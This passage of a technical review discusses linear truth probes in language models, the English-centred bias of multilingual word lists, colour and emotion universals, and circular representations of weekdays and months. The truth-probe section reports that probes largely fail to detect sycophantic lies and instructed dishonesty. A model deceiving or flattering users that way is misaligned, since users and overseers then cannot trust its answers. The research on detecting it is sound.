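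The best-known failure concerns negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's did badly on statements containing "not". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024, which is that models use two directions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

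(t × g, t × p × q)

where g is the strength of a general truth direction and q is the strength of a direction that flips with negation. Taking the mean difference between true and false affirmative statements gives a direction proportional to (g, q). Its score for a negated statement is

g × tg + q × (−tq) = t(g² − q²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is larger than q, performs at chance if they are equal, and gets every answer backwards if q is larger. Training on affirmative and negated statements together cancels q and leaves the direction (g, 0), which classifies both kinds of statement correctly.

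The tests by Poulis and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B fit this account well. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so it sorted them almost perfectly in reverse. This is probably because these layers register whether a city and a country belong together, and a match makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about a third of the variance. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the flipping one, and a probe trained on the same data also worked on negated statements. Two studies of the same model could therefore get different results on negation just because they used different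 layers.

Results may also depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They suspected that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe, though they used a lenient standard, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. According to Poulis and colleagues, their probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions.

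### Harder tasks and longer conversations

A probe can transfer to a very different dataset. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated ones. The sums and the statements share almost no words, so memorised vocabulary can't explain this result.

Probes did much worse on counting. Each statement listed some cities and gave the number that were in a certain country. One set used lists of two cities and another used lists of five. A probe trained on the short lists scored 0.57 on the long ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the long lists. The activations contained information about which counts were correct, but the first probe's direction missed most of it. Both sets had the same subject, so a study that varied only the topic would not have found this failure.

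The position of a false statement also affects how well probes work. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier.

### One truth direction or several?

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict if the model's own answer is right. They used seven sets of questions and mainly studied Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets that test factual recall, but mostly failed to transfer between these and sets on biology or mathematics. Such a probe may partly measure how hard a question looks, which could explain some of the difference from the results on true and false statements.

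They overstate the case in calling the directions nearly orthogonal on the grounds that most of the cosines were below 0.5. Two random directions in this model would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. Their test with held-out datasets is more convincing. A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions did as well as that second probe.

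Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both general and specific truth directions exist. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth, from definitions and scientific facts to fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. The probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. There, a true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that tracked only factual truth should score below 0.5.

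Their study also shows why low cosines between probes can mislead. Suppose two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they seem to be nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the second number hardly affects either probe's scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

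weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

For the two probes above, the weighted cosine is 0.998. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. One of the two probes was trained on that type of item and is nearly always right, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. The warning about ordinary cosines still applies, including to the value of 0.08 in the image model. Applying each probe to the other dataset is a better test than comparing their directions.

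The main evidence for a fully general direction is a probe trained on all the domains together, which did well on new items from each of them, including sycophantic lies. It was not tested on new domains. If truth lay along (1, 0, 0) for scientific facts and (0, 1, 0) for fiction, training on both would give something like (1, 1, 0), which would work for both even though they share no direction. It would be useless for a third domain along (0, 0, 1). Azizian and colleagues found something like this when one probe trained on all seven of their sets worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate directions.

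The transfer between the five types of truth is better evidence of a shared direction, because each probe was tested on types it had not been trained on. A comparable test for sycophantic lies would train a probe on all the other domains. Ying and colleagues came close to this with probes trained on four of the five types. On sycophantic lies, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, before its training as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. A truth probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after further training, even if the items stay the same.

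## Whose languages and concepts the list represents

Holding out words or whole datasets tests whether a result extends to other items that somebody has collected. In a multilingual study, those items usually start as English words, and translators then look for equivalents in the other languages. A result can therefore hold for every held-out word and still depend on how English divides meanings among its words.

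### One word where English has two

Linguists call the English label for a meaning on a word list its gloss. Researchers usually want one word per gloss in every language, which causes problems when languages divide meanings differently. Czech, for example, has one word, "ruka", for both hand and arm. In *Hand and Arm*, Brown found that 228 of 617 languages use one word for both.

Suppose a model represents each word by one number, with 2 for "hand", 6 for "arm", 12 for "water" and 14 for "stone". Suppose too that the Czech words for water and stone get the same numbers as the English ones, and that "ruka" gets 4, halfway between "hand" and "arm". The list has a slot for each gloss, so "ruka" goes in twice:

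| Pair | Distance in English | Distance in Czech |
|---|---|---|
| hand–arm | 4 | 0 |
| hand–water | 10 | 8 |
| hand–stone | 12 | 10 |
| arm–water | 6 | 8 |
| arm–stone | 8 | 10 |
| water–stone | 2 | 2 |

Five of the six distances differ, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.83 instead of 1. The closest pair is water and stone in English but hand and arm in Czech. One word causes all of these differences, but a researcher who saw only the distances might conclude that the model organises Czech concepts differently.

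The model would probably give "ruka" a somewhat different vector in a natural sentence about gloves than in one about sleeves. The zero doesn't mean that the model or Czech speakers confuse hands with arms.

An average over languages depends on which languages are in the study, so averaging doesn't remove the problem. If the hand–arm distance is 4 in every language with separate words for hand and arm, and 0 in every other language, the average is 2.5 over Brown's 617 languages, 0.5 over the eight Slavic and Baltic languages that Brown lists, and 3.9 over the 60 languages of Australia.

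The result can also depend on the translator. Speakers of Bambara, in Mali, use "bolo" for both hand and arm, but they also have "tègè" for the hand alone. One translator could enter "bolo" for both and get a distance of zero, while another could enter "tègè" for hand and "bolo" for arm and get a larger distance.

### What English glosses hide

English also has words that cover two meanings. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of "funny", which can mean humorous or odd. The gloss "day" can mean the hours of daylight or a period of 24 hours. A translator whose language has a separate word for each meaning must pick one, and the study leaves out the other.

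In *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured how often such mismatches occur. They used Bible translations, in which the same verse has roughly the same meaning in every language. Their program takes an English word, such as "bird", and finds the strings of letters in another language that best match the verses containing it. It then finds the English words that best match those strings. If the search leads back only to "bird", the match is one to one. In Yoruba, the search for "hair" finds "irun", which leads back to both "hair" and "wool".

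The match for "bird" was one to one in 687 of 1,331 languages. In another 579, the strings also matched closely related words such as "dove". This probably overstates the differences in meaning, because the program matches parts of words. For example, it links the Mandarin word for bird to "ostrich" because the Mandarin word for ostrich is a compound that contains it. Even so, "bird" is among the most basic concepts, and only about half the languages had a one-to-one match, so less basic concepts may match less often. Liu and colleagues also found that concrete concepts have one-to-one matches more often than abstract ones.

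Dictionaries also introduce errors. PanLex, a large translation database, has no direct translation of "bird" into Chorote, a South American language. It translates through Gimi instead, in which one word means both bird and louse, and returns the Chorote word for louse. Both meanings are on the Swadesh list, so a study that relied on PanLex could use the same Chorote word for both and report that the model represents the two concepts identically in that language.

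A gloss can also name something that speakers of another language have no word for. The 3,500 or so people of Rossel Island, in Papua New Guinea, speak Yélî Dnye, which has no word for "colour". To ask what colour something is, a speaker asks what its body is like, and the answer may concern its size or taste. Conversely, a list of English glosses has no slot for Mandarin's everyday words for an older brother and a younger brother. A concept left off the list is harder to notice than a missing translation, because it leaves no gap in the data.

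Researchers can reduce these problems with modest effort. They can record every common word for a meaning instead of just one, mark the meanings that share a word, and report results with and without them, as Mathewson did for colexification. They can fix each meaning with a sentence or a picture. They can also ask speakers of several languages to propose items and translate those into English, as well as translating English items into other languages, since only this step can add concepts that English lacks.

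### Galton's problem

In the 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent cases. Neighbouring peoples copy one another, and related peoples inherit customs from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem, and it applies equally to languages.

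In Brown's data, 79% of languages spoken far from the equator have separate words for hand and arm, compared with 48% of those nearer the equator. Brown's explanation is that sleeves and gloves make the parts of the arm more distinct. But 59 of the 60 Australian languages have separate words, and they may have inherited the distinction rather than developed it independently. Without Australia, the figure for languages far from the equator falls to 75%, so the pattern remains.

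Comparing languages within a family may not solve the problem. In the Uto-Aztecan family of North America, 7 of the 8 northern languages have separate words, compared with 4 of the 13 southern ones. But those seven all belong to a single branch, Numic, whose speakers live in one region, so they could amount to a single case.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If L languages come in families of m each, and two languages from the same family correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth

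L / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent languages. With 135 languages in 15 families of nine and a correlation of 0.5, that is 135/5, or 27. Adding more languages from the same 15 families could never raise the figure above 30.

The simplest remedy is to stratify by choosing a fixed number of languages from each family or branch and spreading them over the world's regions. Another is to keep all the languages and add random effects for family and region, as Winter and Grice recommend. Stratifying deals mainly with common ancestry and does less about contact, since unrelated neighbours still borrow from one another and languages everywhere borrow from English.

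A well-stratified sample includes languages such as Lakhota, from the northern United States, and Itelmen, from Siberia's Pacific coast, but NLLB-200 covers neither. Mathewson's results suggest that even in a language the model covers, an unusual vector may reflect too little training text rather than a different concept. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing languages with similar amounts of training text, or by checking the vectors against native speakers' judgements.

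### Studies of people with narrow and broad lists

Linguists and psychologists have debated for decades whether word meanings are mostly universal or mostly cultural. Their large comparative studies have used very different word lists and reached different conclusions.

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, took 22 meanings from a Swadesh list, such as "sun", "river", "stone" and "smoke". They chose 81 languages, stratified by branch and region. They looked up each meaning's translations in a dictionary, then every other meaning of those translations. In Lakhota, for example, one word covers sun, moon and month. They treated two meanings as closer the more often the same word covered both.

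They chose words for landscape and sky as a hard test, because if the environment shapes meanings, the effect should show in these words. They grouped the languages by region, climate and other features, built a tree of the 22 meanings for each group, and compared the trees. For one measure, they took every set of three meanings and checked whether two trees agreed on which two meanings were closest.

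The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets. Shuffling the meanings on one tree would raise that to about 67%, because each set has three possible answers and only one matches. The trees therefore agree more than they would by chance, but far from completely. Random groups of languages of the same sizes disagreed about as much as the actual regions did, so Youn and colleagues found no sign that region mattered. But the groups were small (29 languages for the Americas and 20 for Eurasia), so a moderate effect of culture could easily have gone undetected.

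They concluded that the structure connecting the basic vocabulary they studied comes mainly from universal features of thought and language use. The abstract of the version published in 2016 is worded more cautiously, limiting the result to "a subset of the basic vocabulary" and presenting the method as a way to find out how universal the structure is in other subjects.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages from 10 families. Using word vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia, they found a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the word's translation in a second language. In English, the nearest neighbours of "beautiful" are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with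 similarities of 0.51 to 0.55. Their French translations are less similar to "beau", at 0.20 to 0.32. The alignment score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions, with each language in turn supplying the neighbours.

Words for numbers, time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. Two sets of English vectors trained on different texts averaged only 0.53, so the score for "dog" was fairly high. Languages aligned better if their speakers had similar cultures, even after controls for geography and shared history. Thompson and colleagues used random effects for language family and region to deal with Galton's problem.

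Their scores are noisy and correlate at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are. The scores also depend on what people write about. If Finnish articles mention dogs mostly in hunting and Spanish ones mostly as pets, the score for "dog" will be low, but it is debatable whether the two words differ in meaning.

Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, analysed which of 24 emotion concepts share words in 2,474 languages. The patterns varied a good deal between language families, and families from nearby regions had more similar ones. But every family separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body.

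Two later studies used the same general approach with other items. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* (Liang, Xu and Ran, 2024) studied 60 basic words in 61 languages and described the result as a shared cognitive network. *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* (Tjuka, Forkel and List, 2024) compared body parts, emotions and colours.

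| Study | Items | Languages | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youn and colleagues | 22 (landscape and sky) | 81 | Shared words | Similar in all groups, with no detectable effect of culture |
| Jackson and colleagues | 24 (emotions) | 2,474 | Shared words | Varies with geography, with two universal dimensions |
| Liang and colleagues | 60 (basic words) | 61 | Shared words | A shared network |
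| Tjuka and colleagues | 62 emotions, 21 colours, and body parts | 1,028 | Shared words | Body parts vary least |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1,010 (21 subjects) | 41 | Contexts of use | Varies with culture, geography and history |

### How much of the disagreement comes from the items

The disagreement between Youn and Thompson seems to come more from their measures than from their word lists, even though one list is nearly fifty times as long as the other. Thompson and colleagues checked whether the lists were responsible by computing a shared-word score from a large database of colexifications. The score had no significant relationship with cultural similarity, much as Youn and colleagues had found. Two languages can have the same set of meanings for a word but use them in very different proportions, and a count of shared words misses that difference.

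But the measure can't be the full explanation, because Jackson and colleagues also counted shared words and did find variation by geography. It seems plausible either that emotions vary more than landscape terms or that 81 languages were too few to show an effect that was detectable in a sample thirty times as large.

Tjuka and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the items. Jackson and colleagues had reported that the networks for emotions vary more between language families than those for colours. Tjuka and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer lists of both, and scored the agreement between families on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Body parts scored 0.30, emotions 0.16 and colours 0.14, and the difference between emotions and colours was no longer significant. Tjuka and colleagues suggest that the added concepts may be the reason, but this isn't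 certain because the set of languages had also changed. The sample was also not balanced by family.

The range of subjects on a list may matter more than its length. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis and colleagues, 2023) compared word vectors from 35 languages and found that the relationships between words vary less across languages when the words belong to the same subject than when they belong to different ones. The same pattern appeared in English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages, so translation errors can't be the whole explanation. A list confined to landscape and sky would mostly capture the relationships that vary least.

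A useful experiment would apply Thompson's measure to Youn's 22 meanings. If culture still predicted the alignment, the difference in measures would account for most of the disagreement. If it didn't, the choice of meanings would explain more of it, though a test with so few meanings might again miss a moderate effect.

### Colour from 20 languages to 110

Studying colour seems to avoid the need for glosses, because researchers can show everyone the same colours instead of translating words. Berlin and Kay did this in 1969 with speakers of 20 languages. They asked each person for the smallest set of simple words that could name any colour. They then showed the person a chart of 329 colour chips and asked them to mark all the chips each word covered and the best example of it.

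The best examples of colour terms fell in nearly the same places in every language. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic colour terms from 11 universal categories and add them in a partly fixed order, which Mathewson compared with his colour vectors.

Anthropologists quickly objected to the sample. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, list the main flaws. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialised societies. Most were represented by a single speaker, who lived in the San Francisco Bay area and also spoke English. The similarities could therefore have come from industrialisation or from English.

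The World Color Survey, begun in 1976, was a response to these objections. Linguist-missionaries worked where the speakers lived and collected names for 330 colour chips in 110 unwritten languages from 45 families. They tested an average of 24 people per language, choosing people who spoke no other language where possible. They showed the chips one at a time in a fixed random order (Kay and Cook, 2015, *World Color Survey*).

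Another objection, from the linguist John Lucy, was that Berlin and Kay had judged by eye which colour a category counted as, so they were bound to find universals. Kay and Regier answered with a statistical test. They calculated the centre of each colour term's range, then added up the distances from each centre to the nearest centre in every other language. They compared this total with the totals from 1,000 simulated surveys, in which they had rotated each language's terms around the colour circle by a random angle.

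As a simplified example, suppose one language has terms at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, and another has them at 35, 155 and 275. Each term is 5 degrees from its nearest counterpart. After a random rotation, the gap could be anything from 0 to 60 degrees and would average 30. Rotation keeps the spacing within each language, so sensible spacing alone doesn't count as agreement between languages.

The real terms clustered more tightly than in any of the simulations. They were also closer than expected by chance to the terms in Berlin and Kay's 20 languages, even after Kay and Regier removed the three unwritten languages. Rotating each language separately treats related languages as independent, which makes the p-value too small. Rotating whole families together would be a better test, but most pairs of languages in the survey come from different families, so shared ancestry is unlikely to explain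 the clustering.

This is strong evidence that colour terms cluster around similar points, but it doesn't show that most languages have the 11 English categories. Most of the survey's languages have a single term that covers both green and blue, and almost all lack terms for pink and orange. Anyone who fills 11 colour slots in 135 languages will probably have to use loanwords or phrases in some of them, most often for the colours that come last in Berlin and Kay's order. A model could then reproduce part of that order because of how translators filled the gaps.

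A deeper problem is that the chips differ only in colour, so the person has to answer in terms of colour, even if nobody in the community normally would. Levinson (2001), in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, tested this on Rossel Island. The expressions for red and white are doubled forms of the names for a red parrot and a white cockatoo, and speakers make words for tastes in the same way, such as "sweet" from "honey". The colour expressions also leave much of the chart without a name. Levinson did find support for part of the theory of basic colour terms, since white, black and red were the most established terms.

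Defenders of the theory replied forcefully, and Kay and Berlin (1997) titled one reply to critics *Science ≠ Imperialism*. Kay and Cook report that the languages critics had cited as counterexamples, such as Berinmo in Papua New Guinea, fit the general pattern, but that a few languages nobody had mentioned break it.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Kay and Regier's test rules out the idea that the investigators only imagined the clusters. It leaves open Levinson's claim that some languages have no complete set of colour terms, because it uses whatever terms people gave and leaves out chips without an agreed name. How people use colour may matter as well as perception. In all 110 languages, people can communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and *Color naming across languages reflects color use* links this difference to how people use colour.

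### Colour and emotion in language models

Tests of language models have begun to repeat these comparisons, mostly with far fewer languages. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined how models that process images name colours in ten languages. "Green" was the most common answer in seven, but its share ranged from 31% in Russian to 63% in Italian. The models also shared fewer colour terms in languages that are less prominent in their training data, a difference the study attributes to that imbalance.

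That explanation is reasonable, but the count includes only terms that every model used, so one model that knows a language poorly can shorten that language's list. Comparing each model's terms with those native speakers used for the same colours would show whether the models were missing terms that people use.

Another approach is to test whether a model's colour terms are efficient. More terms allow more precise communication but are harder to learn and remember, and human languages come close to the best possible trade-off. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that colour terms elicited from language models also come close to this trade-off. However, languages with very different numbers of terms all do well on this test, so a model could be efficient in every language while using English colour categories in all of them.

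The evidence for emotions is mixed. *CULEMO* (2025), which introduces a test of how well models understand emotions across cultures, describes earlier work by Havaldar and colleagues, who placed 271 emotion words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese on a plane of pleasantness and arousal. They found that multilingual models represent the non-English words differently, and that GPT-3.5 knew little about how pride and shame differ between the United States and Japan. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) still reports a mismatch between language models and human cultural norms for emotion.

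*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from 26 emotion categories in English and Chinese. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category, it collected related words from large studies of people in each language and found the features those words activate. The resulting maps of emotions resembled human ones in both languages.

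Building each category from words that native speakers supplied is better than relying on a single translation of a word like "joy". But both maps have the same 26 categories, so the study couldn't have revealed an emotion that only Chinese speakers distinguish. Two languages are also too few to distinguish a universal pattern from a similarity between these two.

The main axis in Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 emotion vectors, all based on English words, matched people's ratings of pleasantness. Pleasantness is one of the two dimensions Jackson and colleagues found in every language family, so the axis would probably also appear with words from other languages. Which emotions lie close together varied much more between families, so results from an English list give little reason to expect the same groupings in Chinese or Yoruba.

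## What a claim of universal structure needs

One could call both findings about pleasantness universal, but the one about Claude's emotion vectors concerns a single model tested in English, and the one about language families concerns how people use words. Someone who says that concepts have a universal structure may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Rival explanations |
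|---|---|---|
| One model arranges concepts alike in different languages | The same concepts in many languages, and a test of whether the model uses the shared part | Training on translations, shared spellings |
| Separately trained models arrange concepts alike | Models with no common parameters or training text, compared with mismatched items | Copies or translations of the same text in both training sets, regularities in which words occur together |
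| Models and people arrange concepts alike | Human judgements or brain data for the same items, and a comparison with simple text statistics | People wrote the text that the models learned from |

Mathewson's additive model of concepts and languages bears only on the first claim, and the translation model he used is hard to use as evidence even for that. Training a model to produce the same French sentence from English and from Turkish rewards it for giving the English and Turkish sentences similar vectors, which is the alignment the researcher hopes to find.

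### Seven days in a circle

Days of the week and months are a useful test case because a word list can include all seven days and all twelve months, so there is no sampling error over items.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into features. They grouped features that point in similar directions and plotted the activations for each group. In both models, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

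Seven points can go round a circle in (7 − 1)!/2 = 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, so the days of the week would fall in calendar order by chance once in 360 times. For the 12 months, the chance is about one in 20 million. Engels and colleagues plotted the axes that showed the circles most clearly, which could make the result look stronger than it is. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the order of the days without choosing axes. In the three models they studied, the shortest round trip through the average vectors for the days follows the calendar.

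To test whether models use the circles for weekdays and months, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing. Having a circle therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

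The evidence is better for Llama and Mistral. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. The circle evidently carries the information about which day it is. But the model may not use the circle to calculate the answer, because Gupta and colleagues cite later work showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without calculating with it.

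The result is also weak evidence about other concepts. Engels and colleagues found three clear circles among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, and these were for days, months and years of the twentieth century. They say they don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

### Why text produces a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from how often words occur near each other. Their starting point is an association score, roughly

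M(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. The score is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts. Systems such as Word2Vec in effect choose vectors whose dot products reproduce these scores as well as possible.

For months, the score depends almost entirely on the interval. March and April are about as strongly associated as September and October. An invented example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose each season has a score of 2 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −2 with the opposite one. These four vectors have exactly those dot products:

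- spring (1.41, 0)
- summer (0, 1.41)
- autumn (−1.41, 0)
- winter (0, −1.41)

They lie on a circle in the right order, although nothing in the calculation mentions a circle or a year. For n equally spaced words, let C(d) be the score for two words d steps apart. The vector for the word at position t is then

√(2/n) × (√λ₁ cos(2πt/n), √λ₁ sin(2πt/n), √λ₂ cos(4πt/n), √λ₂ sin(4πt/n), …)

with λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/n), where d runs from 0 to n − 1. The first two numbers go round a circle once a year, the next two go round twice, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. This makes λ₁ the largest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a simple circle. Sequences that don't wrap round, such as historical years, give an open curve instead.

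They then deleted all the associations between months from a table for 25,000 words in Wikipedia. This removed only 144 of 625 million entries, but those were the entries that seemed to produce the circle. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though they left "May" out of the plot. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so associations with such words are enough to put the months in order. A handful of seasonal words was enough, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

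The proofs cover simple word vectors, but the predicted shapes also match those in large language models. In these models, context can make the circle of months clearer, for example by showing that "May" is a month.

The circle is still real under this explanation, but if any model that learns from enough text will have one, finding it in ten models is closer to one observation about text than to ten independent observations about models. The explanation also allows models to differ in what else they associate with the months. A model trained only on Australian text should still put the months in order, but it would presumably associate "beach" with January instead of July.

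Translation adds another complication. In Mandarin, each month's name is a number from 1 to 12 followed by the word for month. A model could get most of the order from the numbers alone, so a better test is whether December and January lie next to each other. If the model relied only on the numbers, the two months would be at opposite ends of an open curve.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

A list of the seven weekdays is complete only for claims about those days. Researchers sometimes make the broader claim that a model represents time as a continuous circle, which includes the points between the days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where the representation of "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

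Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. To test whether the model uses the position between days, the researchers moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

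Expressions of doubt didn't produce activations in the gaps between days on the circle either. With "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation usually stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked at 32,799 short excerpts from the web that end in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together, much as a language shifts all its words in Mathewson's model. After they subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

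On this evidence, the model represents the seven weekdays as separate points in a circular order, and the curve that researchers draw through them has little meaning between the points. Gupta and colleagues warn that continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently, because weekdays are discrete. So even the finding that the points are separate may not extend to other concepts.

### Moving a concept between languages

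A model can have similar vectors for a concept in two languages without using a shared concept. A stronger test is activation patching, in which researchers take the activation for a concept from one language, insert it while the model is processing text in another, and see what the model writes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this mainly with Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

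| Layer of the copied activation | What the model tended to write |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle layers, the patch changed the language but not the concept, so the model seems to determine the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues then changed the concept while keeping the output language the same. They replaced the activations at the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book", and the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

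This could still mean that the model has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To test that, they averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each language had its own unrelated representation, the average should be a useless mixture. Instead, the model became more likely to write the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not have this effect. The result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

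This is strong evidence for a shared component, but it doesn't show that the representation is independent of language. If each vector is the sum of a concept part, a language part and a remainder, averaging over five languages keeps the concept part and cuts the variance of independent remainders to a fifth. The test can therefore succeed even if the remainders are quite large. Dumas and colleagues accept that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways.

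Their items were also favourable. The concepts came from a list of words that people can easily picture, and the 200 pairs of prompts in the first experiment used only 41 concepts on one side and 38 on the other. They give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they did not test.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 398 nouns, including abstract ones, and applied it to 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Shared representations appeared early in training and continued to improve, but how well a language fitted them depended on how much training data there was in that language.

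They also read the translations themselves, which changed how they interpreted some apparent gains. When EuroLLM translates the French word "coin", which means corner, it often copies the word, because "coin" is also an English word. The activation averaged over other languages doesn't have this ambiguity, so inserting it can make the model write "corner". This raises the score without making the model better at translating. Similarly, "femme" can mean woman or wife, and the answer "woman" counts as an error if the dataset expects "wife". An inserted activation can determine which sense the model chooses.

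Some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found from averaging may have the same cause. They counted several translations of each word as correct, which helps with synonyms, but scored only the first token of the answer. Körner and colleagues scored whole words instead, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token. The method is most informative when the words have one clear translation and researchers check what the model would have written without the patch.

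Patching also can't show why the shared representation exists. EuroLLM's training data included translations, mostly to or from English in the first 90% of training and among many languages in the last 10%. Translation accuracy for the less common languages rose in that last phase, but so did the share of high-quality text, so either change could explain the improvement. Ruling out translations as the cause of the shared representation would require models trained without them.

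### Models that learned different languages

The Goldfish models provide this test. They are a family of small language models, each trained separately on one of 350 languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the models for nine languages, in 36 pairs. The models share a design but no parameters, vocabulary or training text. An audit found that English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other eight languages.

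Zhou and colleagues first gave each model the same sentences in its own language and compared the activations with CKA. They used the uncorrected score but also calculated it for shuffled sentences as a baseline. In the last layer, the average was 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For individual words within the sentences, the averages were 0.38 and 0.03. Both results are well above chance, but much of the agreement between whole sentences could come from their general topic.

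Models agreed more when they were trained on more text and when their languages had similar grammar. Grammatical distance was the best predictor of agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The English and German pair scored 0.82, while the Chinese and Arabic pair scored 0.64. If the models had converged only on concepts that are independent of language, grammar shouldn't matter this much.

The main result also holds outside the Goldfish family. Five larger models from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

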